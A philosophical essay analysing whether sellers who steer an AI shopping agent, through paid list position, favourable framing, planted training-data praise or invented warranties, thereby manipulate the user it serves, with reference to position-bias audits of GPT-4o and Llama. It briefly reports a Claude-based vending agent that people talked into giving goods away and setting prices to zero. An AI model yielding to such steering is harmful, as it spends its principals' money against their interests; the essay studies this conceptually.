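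A better objection is that it's unclear what Ana is mistaken about. B is a good pair of headphones and costs what the screen says, so her mistake has to be believing that the agent picked B on the merits. A user who approves by reflex may not believe that, in which case premise 3 is false and the influencer hasn't misled her. The same trick would then manipulate a trusting user but not an indifferent one, though both pay the extra $13. Lies also deceive only the people who believe them, so this difference may be less arbitrary than it seems.

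### The agent's choice counts as hers

The representation route doesn't depend on what Ana believes about B:

1. Ana authorises the agent to choose for her.
2. A choice that an authorised delegate makes within its authority counts as the principal's own.
3. If a choice counts as Ana's, a defect in how it came about is a defect in her choosing.
4. The influencer deliberately caused such a defect.

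*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* supports premise 2. It draws on Hobbes and Locke for the view that a principal exercises an entitlement she already has through her delegate, who claims no new one. The law likewise lets an agent with authority bind its principal to third parties, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains.

Premise 3 is much less secure. Attributing an act to someone makes her answerable for it, but it doesn't give her the state of mind that produced it. If Ana's lawyer signs a contract while drunk, Ana may have to honour it even though she was sober. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) makes a similar distinction for software. The mandate a principal gives an agent is not automatically identical to the intentions, policies or values by which the agent selects its behaviour. General priors and acquired habits of attention also influence what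 the agent treats as important. GPT-4o's preference for the word "keep" over "returns" is one such habit. Ana may not share it, and she didn't ask the agent to apply it.

Premise 2 also has a limit, since an agent can exceed its authority. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* uses the term "agency loss" for cases where an agent departs from what its principal authorised or expected. If steering led the agent to spend $1,430 on headphones, nobody would call that Ana's choice, whereas an extra $13 falls easily within a request for "good headphones". The representation route therefore works best for small distortions and fails as they grow. This is odd if the route is meant to explain how an influencer manipulates Ana, because we might expect the largest distortions to be the clearest cases.

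A defender could point out that people say a company "was deceived" when a supplier deceived its purchasing manager. That is natural because a company has no mind apart from the people who act for it. But Ana has her own mind, and nothing has happened to it. Still, she was exercising her autonomy through the agent, and somebody interfered with that. This supports the weaker conclusion that the influencer manipulated a choice made on Ana's behalf, but it doesn't show that he manipulated Ana.

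### The agent as part of her mind

In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed that objects outside the body can be literally part of a person's mind. Carter and Palermos, in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*, built an argument about assault on this idea in 2016:

1. Intentional harm to a part of a person that is responsible for her mental faculties is personal assault.
2. External devices can partly constitute those faculties, if she has integrated them into her thinking in the right way.
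3. Therefore, intentionally compromising such a device plausibly counts as personal assault.

Carter and Palermos illustrate this with the artist Neil Harbisson, who was born able to see only in monochrome and has a device attached to his skull that turns colours into sounds. In 2012 police at a demonstration tried to pull it off. If the officers had damaged it so that it inverted his colours, Carter and Palermos argue, treating this as mere property damage would show a prejudice in favour of biological parts. In a passage quoted in Autonomy's *The ethics of extension*, Chalmers says much the same about smartphones. If a phone is part of its owner, he argues, stealing it is more like assault than theft.

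Even if a device is part of someone's mind, an influencer manipulates her through it only by leaving it working and distorting what it contributes to her thinking. Smashing it isn't manipulation. Harbisson's inverted colours come close to this kind of distortion, and so would a shopping agent that still compared products but weighed them wrongly.

But Ana's agent probably doesn't meet the condition in premise 2. Carter and Palermos require continuous two-way interaction, so dense that one can't separate the person's inputs from the device's outputs. Someone working through a hard calculation with pen and paper meets this test, because what she writes changes what she thinks next, which changes what she writes. A shopping list fails it because, although the list affects the shopper when she reads it, there is no continuing exchange between them. Ana sends a request, does something else, and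 gets a result, which is closer to using a list than to working on paper.

The case for counting an agent as part of Ana's thinking might be stronger if she had corrected it over hundreds of purchases than if she had installed it yesterday. Carter and Palermos imagine two people who lose the use of their laptops to the same malicious program. One has a new laptop and has suffered property damage. The other has spent two years arranging his folders, shortcuts and settings around the way he works, and on their view he is the victim of an assault. But most of Ana's exchanges with the agent take place between purchases, and she may be asleep while it is choosing. As an agent does more of the choosing by itself, it interacts with its user less, so this route gets weaker.

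Another objection is that devices are too easy to replace to be parts of a person. Carter and Palermos reply that, by this reasoning, attacking someone's artificial leg would be mere property damage once artificial legs were good enough. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't make Ana's agent any better integrated. Carter and Palermos also don't try to prove that minds extend into devices, and say only that extended assault deserves serious consideration.

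### Only her circumstances change

On the situation route, the influencer gets the agent to pick B, so Ana faces a screen that offers only B or finds B on her doorstep. He arranged this to get her money. If deliberately arranging a person's circumstances to get something from her can be manipulation, as it seems to be in Smith's case, then he has manipulated her. This argument doesn't depend on Ana's state of mind, whether she trusts the agent, or how closely she works with it.

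This covers far too much. A seller who cuts his price also changes Ana's circumstances to get her money, and nobody would call that manipulation, so something has to separate acceptable arrangements from the rest. Noggle suggests that situational manipulation in politics may be a kind of power grab, which exploits rules meant for other purposes. Drawing electoral districts, for example, was supposed to be an administrative task. One could similarly argue that a product ranking exists to help buyers find what suits them, and that B's seller has used it for something else. The argument is weaker if everyone knows that positions are for sale. And if the misuse of a ranking is what makes the arrangement objectionable, it is unclear what calling it "manipulation" adds.

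In Noggle's comparison, a trap closes off options, while a trick gets someone to choose one option without removing the others. Traps usually need some trickery too, since they work best when the victim doesn't notice them. Ana's approval screen is at most a loose trap, because A is still on sale and she could find it in a few minutes. She hasn't looked because she gave that job to the agent.

### When Ana approves, and when she never looks

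How much Ana delegates affects which routes are open. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) gives a shopping agent five steps: recommend, shortlist, add to the cart, go to checkout and purchase. Many people would stop it before the purchase. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 everyday and work scenarios. Their willingness to delegate varied a lot with the task, but in written answers they tended to prefer that AI do much of the work while a human keeps oversight, approval or the final decision.

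The table shows how the routes fare under different kinds of delegation.

| Route | Ana approves each purchase | Ana never sees the purchase | A human assistant replaces the agent | A thermostat replaces the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Open if she relies on the advice | Closed until she learns of it | Open if he advises her | Open only if she believes the display |
| Representation | Covers the search only | Covers the whole choice | Covers whatever he decides | Closed |
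| Extension | Weak | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Situation | Changes her decision | Changes only the outcome | Open | Open, but "sabotage" fits better |

When Ana approves each purchase, the report route is the most convincing. The representation route applies to less, because she decides for herself whether to buy B, but it still applies to the agent's decision to discard A, which she had no chance to review. If the agent instead showed her a shortlist with both products, the representation route would largely cease to apply. She could see the $13 difference, although B's place at the top might still influence her directly.

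Now suppose that Ana lets the agent buy anything under $150 without asking. The report route doesn't apply at the time of purchase, because she hears nothing before the agent spends the money. It may apply later, if she decides not to return B because she assumes her agent chose well. The extension route doesn't apply either, since she and the agent exchange nothing while it chooses. On the situation route, her case now resembles gerrymandering. The influencer hasn't changed any decision of hers, because she never made one about B, and by Mills's usage he hasn't manipulated her. Only the representation route still implies a defect in her choosing, and that implication depends on the route's doubtful third premise.

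The approval step therefore makes it more plausible that an influencer has manipulated Ana, even though it is there to protect her. To approve a purchase she has to judge it herself, and the influencer can mislead her judgment. She is still better off with the step, because she can refuse. How much she has lost is a separate question from whether she was manipulated, since someone who never looks at their purchases can lose a great deal without being manipulated.

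*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists a vending agent, built on the language model Claude, that people talked into giving goods away and setting prices to zero. After three weeks the business was broke. It is natural to say that these people manipulated the agent and ruined the business. To say that they also manipulated the owners, we would need an account of what the owners came to believe.

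### A human assistant and a thermostat

Replacing the agent with a person removes any doubt about whether the intermediary can be manipulated. Suppose Ana's assistant, Ben, does her shopping, and B's seller uses the wording from the Frame case on him. If Ben then tells Ana that B is the better buy and she believes him, the report route works just as it did with software. If he pays with her card without telling her anything, most people would probably say that the seller manipulated Ben at Ana's expense. Ben has all the judgement anyone could want in a delegate, yet a defect in his reasoning doesn't become a defect in hers. This is further evidence against the third premise of the representation route. The extension route doesn't help either, since few people would regard Ben as part of Ana's mind.

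The thermostat case is at the opposite extreme. Ana sets the heating to 20 degrees. Her housemate wants it warmer, so he holds a bag of ice against the thermostat, which registers 12 degrees and keeps the boiler running. Ana pays for the gas. As in the Lie case, a third party feeds false information to a device, the device acts on it, and the person it serves bears the cost. The housemate has tampered with Ana's heating, but it would be strange to say that he has manipulated her.

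The representation route explains why. Ana had already chosen 20 degrees, and the ice prevented the thermostat from carrying out that choice but didn't change it or replace it with another. The situation route applies, but it would apply equally if her housemate had left a window wide open to keep the boiler on. The report route applies only if Ana looks at the display, sees 12 degrees and believes it, in which case her housemate has deceived her. A report can therefore mislead her even if the device producing it has no judgement, as with a doctored kitchen scale.

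The definitions in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which describe influence on AI agents by how it works, suggest that a shopping agent, unlike a thermostat, can be persuaded. The paper defines deception as introducing false inputs about the facts, and the ice comes close to that. It defines persuasion as providing information, arguments or framings that the target incorporates into its reasoning, until it prefers the requested action. How someone describes the temperature makes no difference to a thermostat, so the thermostat example has a counterpart to the Lie case but not to the Frame case.

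The Order case is less clear. A simple script that always buys the first search result also responds to order, but it doesn't weigh the options. Llama 3.1 8B behaved almost like such a script in the audit by Buecheler and colleagues, nearly always picking the first card. With GPT-4o, a small price difference was enough to outweigh first position. Paying to be first works on both models, but it influences anything like a judgement only in GPT-4o.

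Cohen's account of manipulation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, points the same way. He holds that to see an influence as manipulation is to see it as operating someone like a mechanism. The metaphor adds nothing when applied to a thermostat, which already is a mechanism. A language model is a machine too, but the people who bankrupted the vending business had to persuade it through conversation, which can't be done with a thermostat.

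Whether influencing an agent counts as manipulating the person it serves depends on her instruction as well as the agent's capacity to weigh reasons. Suppose Ana had told the same agent to buy whichever of the two pairs was cheaper, and it had bought B, the more expensive pair, because B was at the top of the list. Ana had already decided how to choose, and the influence stopped the agent from carrying out her decision. This is closer to the ice example than to manipulation, and "sabotage" describes it better, however sophisticated the agent is.

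"Good headphones" leaves open what counts as good and whether a reassuring return rate is worth $13. The agent has to weigh one thing against another to answer, and the influencer changes its answer. He can't have sabotaged Ana's decision on these points, because she hadn't made one. "Manipulation" starts to fit better when the principal leaves open a question that requires such weighing, and the influence affects how the agent does it. A single trade-off between price and quality is enough. But the influencer is then manipulating the agent's choice. To say that he has manipulated Ana as well, one would have to find a mistake in her own reasoning, or use the word in the broad sense that covers what Smith did to the psychiatrist.

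## Manipulation as bypassing reason

Many philosophers think that a manipulator bypasses the target's reason instead of engaging it. If they are right, whether an influencer has manipulated Ana depends on what happened to her own reasoning. In the strongest version of this claim, manipulation skips deliberation altogether. Weaker versions require only that the influence is hidden, is non-rational, or makes the target respond worse to reasons.

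### Influence that skips deliberation

On the literal version, a manipulator influences the target in a way that doesn't engage the target's rational capacities at all. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, lists these capacities: the abilities to revise beliefs by the basic rules of logic, to judge options by one's own beliefs, values and preferences, to adjust all of these when new information arrives, and to act on one's judgement about what one has most reason to do.

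The examples that fit this version are extreme. In one, which Gorin takes from the philosopher Alfred Mele, a dean who wants an academic called Beth to work harder hires psychologists to brainwash her. They give her the values of a tireless scholar and remove whatever held her back. Subliminal advertising would be another example if it worked as well as popular stories suggest, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that very unlikely.

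Gorin rejects the literal version because of a case he calls Election. Jones is running for US president and needs the votes of religious conservatives. He is very sceptical about God and Scripture, but he quotes the Bible at his public appearances. If this wins him votes, he has plausibly manipulated the voters. Yet his plan depends on their reasoning, since they have to notice the references, infer that he is like them, and treat that as a reason to vote for him. The literal version also leaves out guilt trips, exaggeration and most other everyday tactics, because none of them shuts down the target's thinking.

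### Hidden influence

Influence might count as manipulation simply because the target doesn't notice it. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as deliberately and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Influence is covert if the target isn't consciously aware of it and "couldn't easily become aware" of it by trying to understand what was affecting her decision.

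Defining manipulation as hidden influence explains why people feel "played", as Susser and colleagues put it, when they discover they have been manipulated. It also helps separate manipulation from coercion. Klenk (2021) describes the difficulty in *(Online) manipulation*. If a target can see the influence and goes along with it willingly, it is unclear what is wrong, but if she goes along unwillingly, the influence looks like coercion. Hidden influence can fall between these two cases, although Klenk rejects this solution.

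Open nagging is the standard counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor its purpose, yet many people would call it manipulative. Guilt trips and peer pressure can be just as open. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation succeeds only while the target is unaware of it, because a person who knows about an influence can take it into account. They reply that someone who openly plays on guilt has probably tried to hide the tactic and failed. This reply fits a clumsy guilt trip better than it fits the teenager's nagging, which was never meant to be hidden.

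Klenk adds that concealment isn't sufficient for manipulation either. A patient may not notice what a nurse does during an operation, but the nurse isn't manipulating anyone. The full definition excludes this case because the nurse exploits no weakness in the patient's decision-making, but the slogan "manipulation is hidden influence" is too broad by itself.

### Non-rational influence

The philosopher Joseph Raz, whom the encyclopedia quotes, wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". He doesn't mention concealment. One way to develop his account is to say that manipulation brings something other than a reason into the target's deliberation. She could then be manipulated even if she deliberates at length and knows exactly what the manipulator is doing. Nagging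 would count, because a parent who gives in to a child's nagging about a phone just to stop the noise hasn't learned anything about the merits of the phone.

Graphic health warnings are a problem for this version. A smoker who already knows the risks learns nothing from a picture of a diseased lung, but the picture may still frighten him into quitting, and it isn't obviously manipulative. Moral arguments often work similarly, by asking someone to imagine how he would feel if another person did to him what he is about to do. A defender of the definition could count fitting emotions as responses to reasons, since fear is a sensible response to lung cancer. But the defender would then have to say which emotional appeals are fitting, which is very close to the question the definition was supposed to answer.

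### Influence that makes someone respond worse to reasons

The most permissive versions focus on the damage to the target's reasoning. Three of them appear in the encyclopedia:

- Jason Hanna suggested in 2015 that manipulation, or at least some types of it, involves "the intentional use of nonrational means of influence", and that these means must "affect the target's deliberation for the worse".
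- Gorin, in 2018, described manipulation as "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons". He added that this need not bypass or subvert the target's rationality.
- Massimo Renzo wrote in 2025 that it involves "intentionally interfering with their efforts to adequately respond to their reasons for action". The manipulator's aim is that people either fail to do what they have reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason.

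Hanna's wording accounts for the health warning, which makes the smoker respond better to a reason he already had. It also explains what is wrong with many framings. In Gorin's 2014 paper, a ninety-year-old patient insists on a treatment that her doctor considers futile. He tells her how many patients don't survive it instead of how many do, and she turns it down. The doctor has used an existing flaw in her reasoning, without clouding her mind with fear or anything else, to lead her to a decision that her own values don't support.

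Gorin imagines a doctor who uses the same technique, framing, to help a severely depressed patient make the decision that fits her own considered judgement. The patient responds to her reasons better than she otherwise would, but Gorin still considers this manipulation, though not wrong. In another of his cases, someone gives a friend sound advice for two months to make a future lie believable, but has to leave the country before telling it. Everything the friend came to believe was true and well supported, yet Gorin thinks the friend was manipulated all along. His 2018 wording can cover both cases because it concerns how the influencer chooses the influence and doesn't require the target to reason badly.

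Renzo (2021), in *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm*, adds a condition that is important for delegation. A manipulator must exploit the target's own ability to deliberate, so that the target makes the decision himself. Hitting someone on the head also stops him responding to reasons, but it doesn't meet this condition, so it isn't manipulation. Tom Sawyer does meet it when he pretends to enjoy painting the fence and his friends decide for themselves to paint it. Renzo thinks the wrong of manipulation is so insidious because the target's own deliberation is used in this way.

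### Whether a language model has reasoning to bypass

Philosophers wrote these definitions with people in mind. For Susser and colleagues, something can be manipulated only if it makes decisions that the influence can interfere with. They set aside the broader sense in which anyone can manipulate anything, as pilots manipulate the controls of a plane.

The experiments on shopping agents suggest that a model has something like the capacities Gorin describes. GPT-4o hardly ever paid 10% more for an identical product. Agents that learned of a tight budget gave price more weight, which resembles judging options by someone's preferences. But the models in the audit could answer only "Left" or "Right". If deliberation must be conscious or take place in written steps, there is no evidence that GPT-4o deliberated in the audit, so a seller may have had no deliberation to bypass.

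A more modest test could be whether a system's choices normally follow the stated facts. An influence would then bypass its reasoning, or whatever stands in for reasoning, if it changed the choice without changing any relevant fact. Researchers can check this without settling whether models are conscious. The test is too easy, because a thermostat would also pass it. It becomes more plausible if the system must also weigh several considerations and change their weights when the request changes. GPT-4o seems to meet that condition, but Llama 3.1 8B, which nearly always picks the first card, does not. A seller who pays for first place can influence Llama's choice more reliably than that of most other models, even though Llama has hardly any reasoning to bypass.

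A spreadsheet with adjustable weights for price and battery life would also pass this test, and few people would say that it reasons. Passing therefore doesn't show that an agent decides for itself what to do, as the people in Renzo's examples do. But if an agent's choices follow the stated facts, there is a standard by which an influence can make them worse, and Hanna's and Gorin's later definitions need little more than that.

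The idea of literally bypassing reason rarely applies to an AI agent. The order of a list, the word "keep" and the price all reach the model in the same input, so there is no separate channel for anything like a subliminal message. The closest equivalent to Beth's brainwashing would be changing the numbers inside the model that determine its responses. The Prior case comes close to this if the praise reached the model in training, because training changes those numbers. But the model also acquired most of its general knowledge through training, including what makes headphones comfortable, so if training counts as bypassing, nearly everything the model knows is suspect.

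The idea of hidden influence is hard to apply to an AI agent because nobody knows whether a model is consciously aware of anything, so it is easier to ask what information the agent has. The agent can see the order of the list, but it may have no information about the payment behind it and probably has none about how the order affects its choice. Similarly, when a cafeteria puts healthy food at eye level, diners can see the food without realising how its position affects them. Susser and colleagues consider that arrangement plausibly manipulative, so the Order case should count too.

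Their reason for caring about concealment applies less well to agents. They argue that a person who knows about an influence can allow for it. Agents, however, mostly keep favouring the top of a page even after researchers tell them to ignore position. Alan Strudler, another philosopher in the encyclopedia's survey, holds that an influence is manipulative if it involves a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". The Order case may not meet this condition for the agent, since awareness seems to make little difference.

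The non-rational version gives a clear result in the Frame case, where the two cards state the same return rate in different words. The Order case is less clear. If a marketplace usually lists better products first, an agent that favours the top of the list is using evidence, and the payment has made that evidence misleading. The agent would then be mistaken about what the order means, so the influence would be closer to trickery.

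Applying the reason-undermining versions requires knowing which reasons count. The encyclopedia raises this as a general difficulty, because "reason" can mean what the facts support or what a person's own evidence supports, among other things. With an agent, it also has to be settled whose reasons count. The agent will neither use the headphones nor pay for them, so it ought to respond to Ana's reasons. The influence in both the Order and Frame cases makes it choose worse by those reasons. The influence also fails to track reasons in Gorin's sense, because a paid position would help a bad pair of headphones as much as a good one.

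### The argument from delegation

It is harder to apply these definitions to Ana. Suppose again that she lets the agent buy anything under $150 without asking her. One could argue as follows:

1. An influence manipulates a person only if it bypasses her reasoning.
2. Ana has handed the choice between A and B to her agent, so she does no reasoning about it.
3. An influence cannot bypass reasoning that would not have taken place anyway.
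4. Therefore, steering the agent does not manipulate Ana.

Premise 3 depends on what would have happened without the influence, since neither Ana nor the victim of a subliminal message reasons about her choice. The victim would have thought about what to drink if she hadn't received the message, but Ana wouldn't have compared A with B even without the paid position. The agent would have bought A, and Ana would have given it just as little thought.

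Premise 1 is the weak point. The voters in the Election case reason throughout, and so does Bianca, a character in Renzo's 2021 paper. Al gives her overwhelming but false evidence that Clint is about to detonate a bomb, and she reasonably concludes that she has a duty to kill him. Renzo accepts an argument by the philosopher Sarah Buss that Bianca's decision is still autonomous. If an optical illusion had produced the same evidence, she would have made the same decision, and it would clearly have been her own. *Autonomy and online manipulation* also maintains that victims of manipulation can remain fully autonomous. Ana could therefore reason faultlessly and still be a victim.

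This helps Ana only if she approves the purchase, because she is then in Bianca's position, reasoning sensibly from a recommendation that doesn't reflect the products' merits. If she never looks at the purchase, giving up premise 1 doesn't help her, because it can be replaced with Renzo's condition that a manipulator has to exploit the target's own deliberation. The influence on Ana's agent never passes through her deliberation, so the argument reaches the same conclusion without claiming that manipulation bypasses anything.

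One reply is that Ana reasoned earlier, when she considered what she wanted and how much time to give it, and put the result into an instruction. Steering the agent defeats that instruction and therefore the reasoning behind it. Renzo's 2025 definition seems to support this reply, since delegating is one of Ana's efforts to respond to her reasons and B's seller interferes with it. So does the idea, in Gorin's 2014 paper, that an influence can subvert someone's reason by preventing it from serving her ends.

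But a courier who steals the headphones also defeats Ana's instruction, and he hasn't manipulated her. A defender would probably say that steering differs from theft because it affects the reasoning Ana delegated. But if her instruction is specific, such as "buy the cheaper pair", influence that defeats it is closer to sabotage than to manipulation. If it is vague, the influence affects questions she left open, and she had done no reasoning on those questions that could be bypassed.

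The defender can answer this objection, because an instruction can set a standard without determining which option meets it. When Ana asked for good headphones, she decided that the agent should choose by what makes headphones good for her, and a paid position is irrelevant to that. The seller made the agent depart from the standard Ana chose. A thief doesn't interfere with the agent's judgement, so this does explain why steering the agent seems closer to manipulation than theft does.

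Gorin's idea of subversion still doesn't show that the seller manipulated Ana, because it requires a change in the person whose reason is subverted, and Ana's beliefs, values and preferences haven't changed. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) give a more promising definition of manipulation as the "covert subversion of another person's decision-making power". The power to decide what Ana buys is still hers when her agent exercises it, so perhaps a seller can subvert it through the agent. But Susser and his coauthors explain subversion as exploiting the target's own weaknesses, and the weakness here is the agent's. To apply their definition, one would have to count Ana's reliance on an agent with this bias as a weakness of hers. There is some case for this, since someone who depends on a poor adviser is easier to exploit, but it stretches a definition that was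 about how people think.

### Hidden from whom?

Being hidden from Ana doesn't distinguish manipulation from innocent influence, because delegation hides nearly everything that influences her agent. She doesn't see the order of the list or the wording of the cards, but she doesn't see the honest test report in the Facts case either.

The second half of Susser and colleagues' definition helps a little. Some agents, such as Muse, keep a record of their actions, so Ana could probably find the test report if she tried. The record might also show the list, but not how its order affected the agent's choice. To learn that, she would have to repeat the request many times with the products switched, as Buecheler and colleagues did in their audit. By this standard, the influence is open in the Facts case and hidden in the Order and Frame cases. But this result depends on the software. If Ana's agent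 kept no record, the report would be hidden from her too, even though the seller had done nothing different, so the seller's intention to hide something has to matter as well.

Strudler's condition works better for Ana than for her agent. If she approves the purchase, we can ask whether she would still have approved it had she known how the agent came to recommend it. In the Order case, she would learn that a payment had tipped the choice, which would give her a reason to look at A. In the Facts case, she would learn that the agent had read a complete and true report, which gives her no reason to doubt its advice. She might still switch if she learned that A was just as good, but that is a fact about A, not about how B's seller influenced the agent. The condition is less useful if Ana never reviews the purchase, because then the seller hasn't changed anything she does.

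### The verdict on the five cases

The table applies each version to the agent. The last column applies Strudler's condition to Ana, assuming she approves the purchase and would care how her agent reached its recommendation.

| Case | Skips the agent's deliberation | Hidden from the agent | Non-rational | Agent responds worse to Ana's reasons | Works only because Ana is unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
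| Order | No | Its effect is | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Frame | No | Its effect is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prior | Only if training counts | Probably | Doubtful | Yes | Probably |
| Facts | No | No | No | Depends which reasons count | No |
| Lie | No | The falsehood is | No | Yes | Yes |

In the Order and Frame cases, every version except literal bypassing suggests that the influencer manipulated the agent. This seems right for the Frame case but may be too harsh for the Order case if the marketplace openly sells positions and the agent's developer could have corrected for them. Under the reason-undermining versions, the influence is still manipulation, because openness doesn't make the agent choose better.

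The versions give different results in the Prior case because true praise gives an agent reasons, and an agent that acts on them isn't obviously irrational. B's maker, however, spreads whatever helps B, so the praise doesn't track reasons in Gorin's sense. But almost all advertising selects its facts this way, so Gorin's wording may make most advertising count as manipulative.

The Facts case shows why it matters whether the agent's choice is judged by its evidence or by the facts. Choosing B is a good response to the agent's evidence, since it knows more about B than about A, but a bad choice given the facts, because A is just as good and costs $13 less. A definition based only on this result would make an honest seller a manipulator. Renzo's requirement of intention avoids that, since the seller didn't publish the report to make anyone reason badly. But the requirement causes a problem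 in the Order case, where the seller wants a sale and may not care whether the agent reasons well or badly. If manipulation requires intending the agent to reason badly, he might not count as a manipulator either.

The Lie case is the most awkward for the account. A warranty is a good reason to pay more, so an agent that believes there is one responds rationally by paying more. The literal and non-rational versions therefore seem to imply that the seller who behaves worst isn't manipulating anyone. Susser and colleagues avoid this by treating deception as a special case of manipulation, in which the influencer plants a false belief, and Renzo's account also covers deception. But neither account easily explains how Ana is manipulated if the agent buys without asking her. The seller invented a warranty to get her money, but her reasoning played no part in the purchase, so on Renzo's view he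 hasn't manipulated her. A defender could accept this and still condemn the lie as fraud, which doesn't require a theory of manipulation.

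## Manipulation as trickery

If manipulation is trickery, the Lie case clearly counts as manipulation, because B's seller gets Ana's agent to believe in a warranty that doesn't exist. It counts however sensibly the agent reasons from that false belief. Extending the trickery account to mistakes other than false beliefs is harder.

In 1996, Noggle described several cases of manipulation that seem to have little in common and argued that in each, one person tries to lead another astray. A swindler poses as a police officer to get a woman's life savings. A car advertisement hints at youth and sex appeal without stating anything false. An adult sulks until his friend gives in. Students of the psychologist B. F. Skinner supposedly paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway.

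### What it means to lead someone astray

Noggle compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that a manipulator can adjust. Each has an ideal setting, and to act manipulatively is to try to move a lever away from its ideal, or further away if it was already off. The ideals are roughly these:

- A belief should be true.
- A person should pay attention to a belief if, and only if, it is true and relevant to her situation. Red herrings violate this ideal, and so does leaving out a relevant fact on purpose.
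- A desire should match what the person thinks she has most reason to do. Someone who tempts a dieter with cake tries to upset that match.
- An emotion should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack reminds his partner Jill that she might lose her job while they are deciding whose family to visit, so that her anxiety will make her easier to bully.

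Influence is manipulative when it leads a person astray, whatever method it uses. A psychologist who conditions a patient to want what the patient already thinks she should want is giving her therapy, and a vivid description of starving children can help a listener give their suffering its proper weight. Frightening health warnings are a problem for definitions based on non-rational influence, but not for this one, because a warning does not lead anyone astray if the fear it causes fits the danger.

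The philosopher Claudia Mills proposed a similar account in 1995, in which a manipulator knowingly offers "bad reasons, disguised as good" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Her account fits the Frame case, where a cheerful phrase looks like a reason to prefer B but describes the same return rate as A's card. Noggle thinks it works less well when the manipulator offers no reasons, as with Skinner's students.

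### Whose idea of a mistake?

People disagree about which facts are relevant and which emotions are appropriate, so the account has to specify whose judgement counts. Noggle chooses the influencer's judgement. Someone who asserts what he believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true, and Noggle wants manipulation to work the same way. Otherwise people could manipulate others without knowing it, and there would be little point in telling them not to. Others, including Jason Hanna, hold that the mental state or reason must actually be faulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anne Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent on the question.

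Two variations on the Lie case favour Noggle's choice of the influencer's standard over a purely objective one. In the first, B's seller sincerely advertises a warranty because his supplier wrongly told him there was one. He hasn't manipulated anyone by the influencer's standard, but a purely objective standard might count him as a manipulator for an honest error. In the second, he invents a warranty without knowing that B's manufacturer really offers one. He is still a liar, but the agent ends up with a true belief, so nothing is wrong with that belief by an objective standard.

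Noggle's standard is too lenient because it clears anyone sincere of manipulation. He accepts that a racist who stirs up fears he thinks justified is not manipulating his audience, though we can condemn him for his racism. Noggle says the same about an advertiser who honestly believes in his message. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, objects that such an account can't ignore whether the influencer's beliefs about the target's ideal state are valid. AI agents make this objection stronger. A seller might sincerely believe that shopping software is meant to pick whatever comes first. If he then paid for first place, he wouldn't be trying to make the agent do anything he regarded as a mistake, so Noggle's standard would clear him too.

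Many sellers will have no opinion on whether their product descriptions mislead. A seller can test hundreds of descriptions, keep the one that sells best and never learn why it works. Two accounts of manipulation cover this indifference. Dunstan (2023), in *Manipulation and Influence*, extends the trickery account to "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, drops the requirement that the manipulator intend to mislead and defines manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the manipulator doesn't choose his method for its potential to reveal reasons to the target.

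Klenk's definition covers the seller who keeps whatever wording sells. But it might also cover the seller in the Facts case, if he published the test report only because agents respond well to test reports. An identical report from a seller who wanted to show buyers what B can do would not count as manipulation. That is hard to accept, because the agent would learn the same things from both reports.

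It may be better to use the two standards for different purposes. Noggle treats "acting manipulatively" as more basic than "being manipulated", and the influencer's own beliefs are a sensible test of how he acted, but they don't settle whether Ana's agent made a mistake. Noggle admits that outsiders can rarely tell whether an influencer meant to lead someone astray, since they would need to know what he thought the right state of mind was and how he expected to change the other person's. An agent's mistakes are often easier to detect. For example, researchers can swap the wording on two product cards and see whether the agent's choice changes.

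### Manipulation without a mistake

Noggle's 2025 book restates his view as the Mistake Account, on which manipulation is influence that operates by inducing a mistake. Cohen, discussing Noggle's earlier trickery account, denies that the target has to make a mistake. In one of his examples, Gabby has no preference between options A and D, but Daphne would benefit greatly if Gabby chose D. Daphne gives her good arguments for moving from A to B, then from B to C, then from C to D. Cohen thinks Daphne has manipulated Gabby, even though every step is reasonable and Gabby was always happy to end up with D.

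The headphones are a similar example if both pairs cost $130. Every model in the audit by Buecheler and colleagues picked the first of two identical cards nearly every time, so paying for first place would probably win the sale. The agent would not be making a bad choice, because the products are equally good and something has to break the tie. Noggle could reply that a paid position is an irrelevant tiebreaker, but so is a coin toss. This problem does not arise in the actual Order case, where B costs $13 more and choosing it is a mistake.

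Noggle considers it trickery to influence a choice by making an irrelevant fact more noticeable. Cohen also defends people who take the food at eye level in a cafeteria. Any creature with limited attention has to start with what it notices first, and someone on a short lunch break may be wise to take the first acceptable dish. This defence is more convincing for an agent facing hundreds of listings that each take time to open than for one that can compare two cards' prices with hardly any effort.

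Cohen also doesn't think that causing a mistake is always manipulation. A stranger asks a man for directions, and the man, who is in a bad mood, says he doesn't know the way although he does. The stranger now believes something false, but the man hasn't tried to understand or exploit how the stranger thinks. By this reasoning, a seller who invents a warranty might be lying to an agent without manipulating. He would be better described as a manipulator if he chose a warranty because he had discovered that agents give warranties a lot of weight. The distinction may be mostly about words, since the seller deceives the agent either way.

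### What counts as a fault in an agent

Noggle wrote about people, and it is doubtful that software has desires or emotions that could fall short of an ideal. But an agent can act on a false claim or give something more weight than it deserves. Calling a weight wrong, unlike calling a claim false, requires a standard for what the weight should be, and there are three obvious candidates.

One standard is Ana's instructions. She asked for good headphones and B is good, so the agent did what she asked in all five cases. If she had set a limit of $140, the same purchase would have been a clear failure. This standard protects people who give detailed instructions much better than people who don't. It also doesn't cover how the agent reached its decision unless the instructions do.

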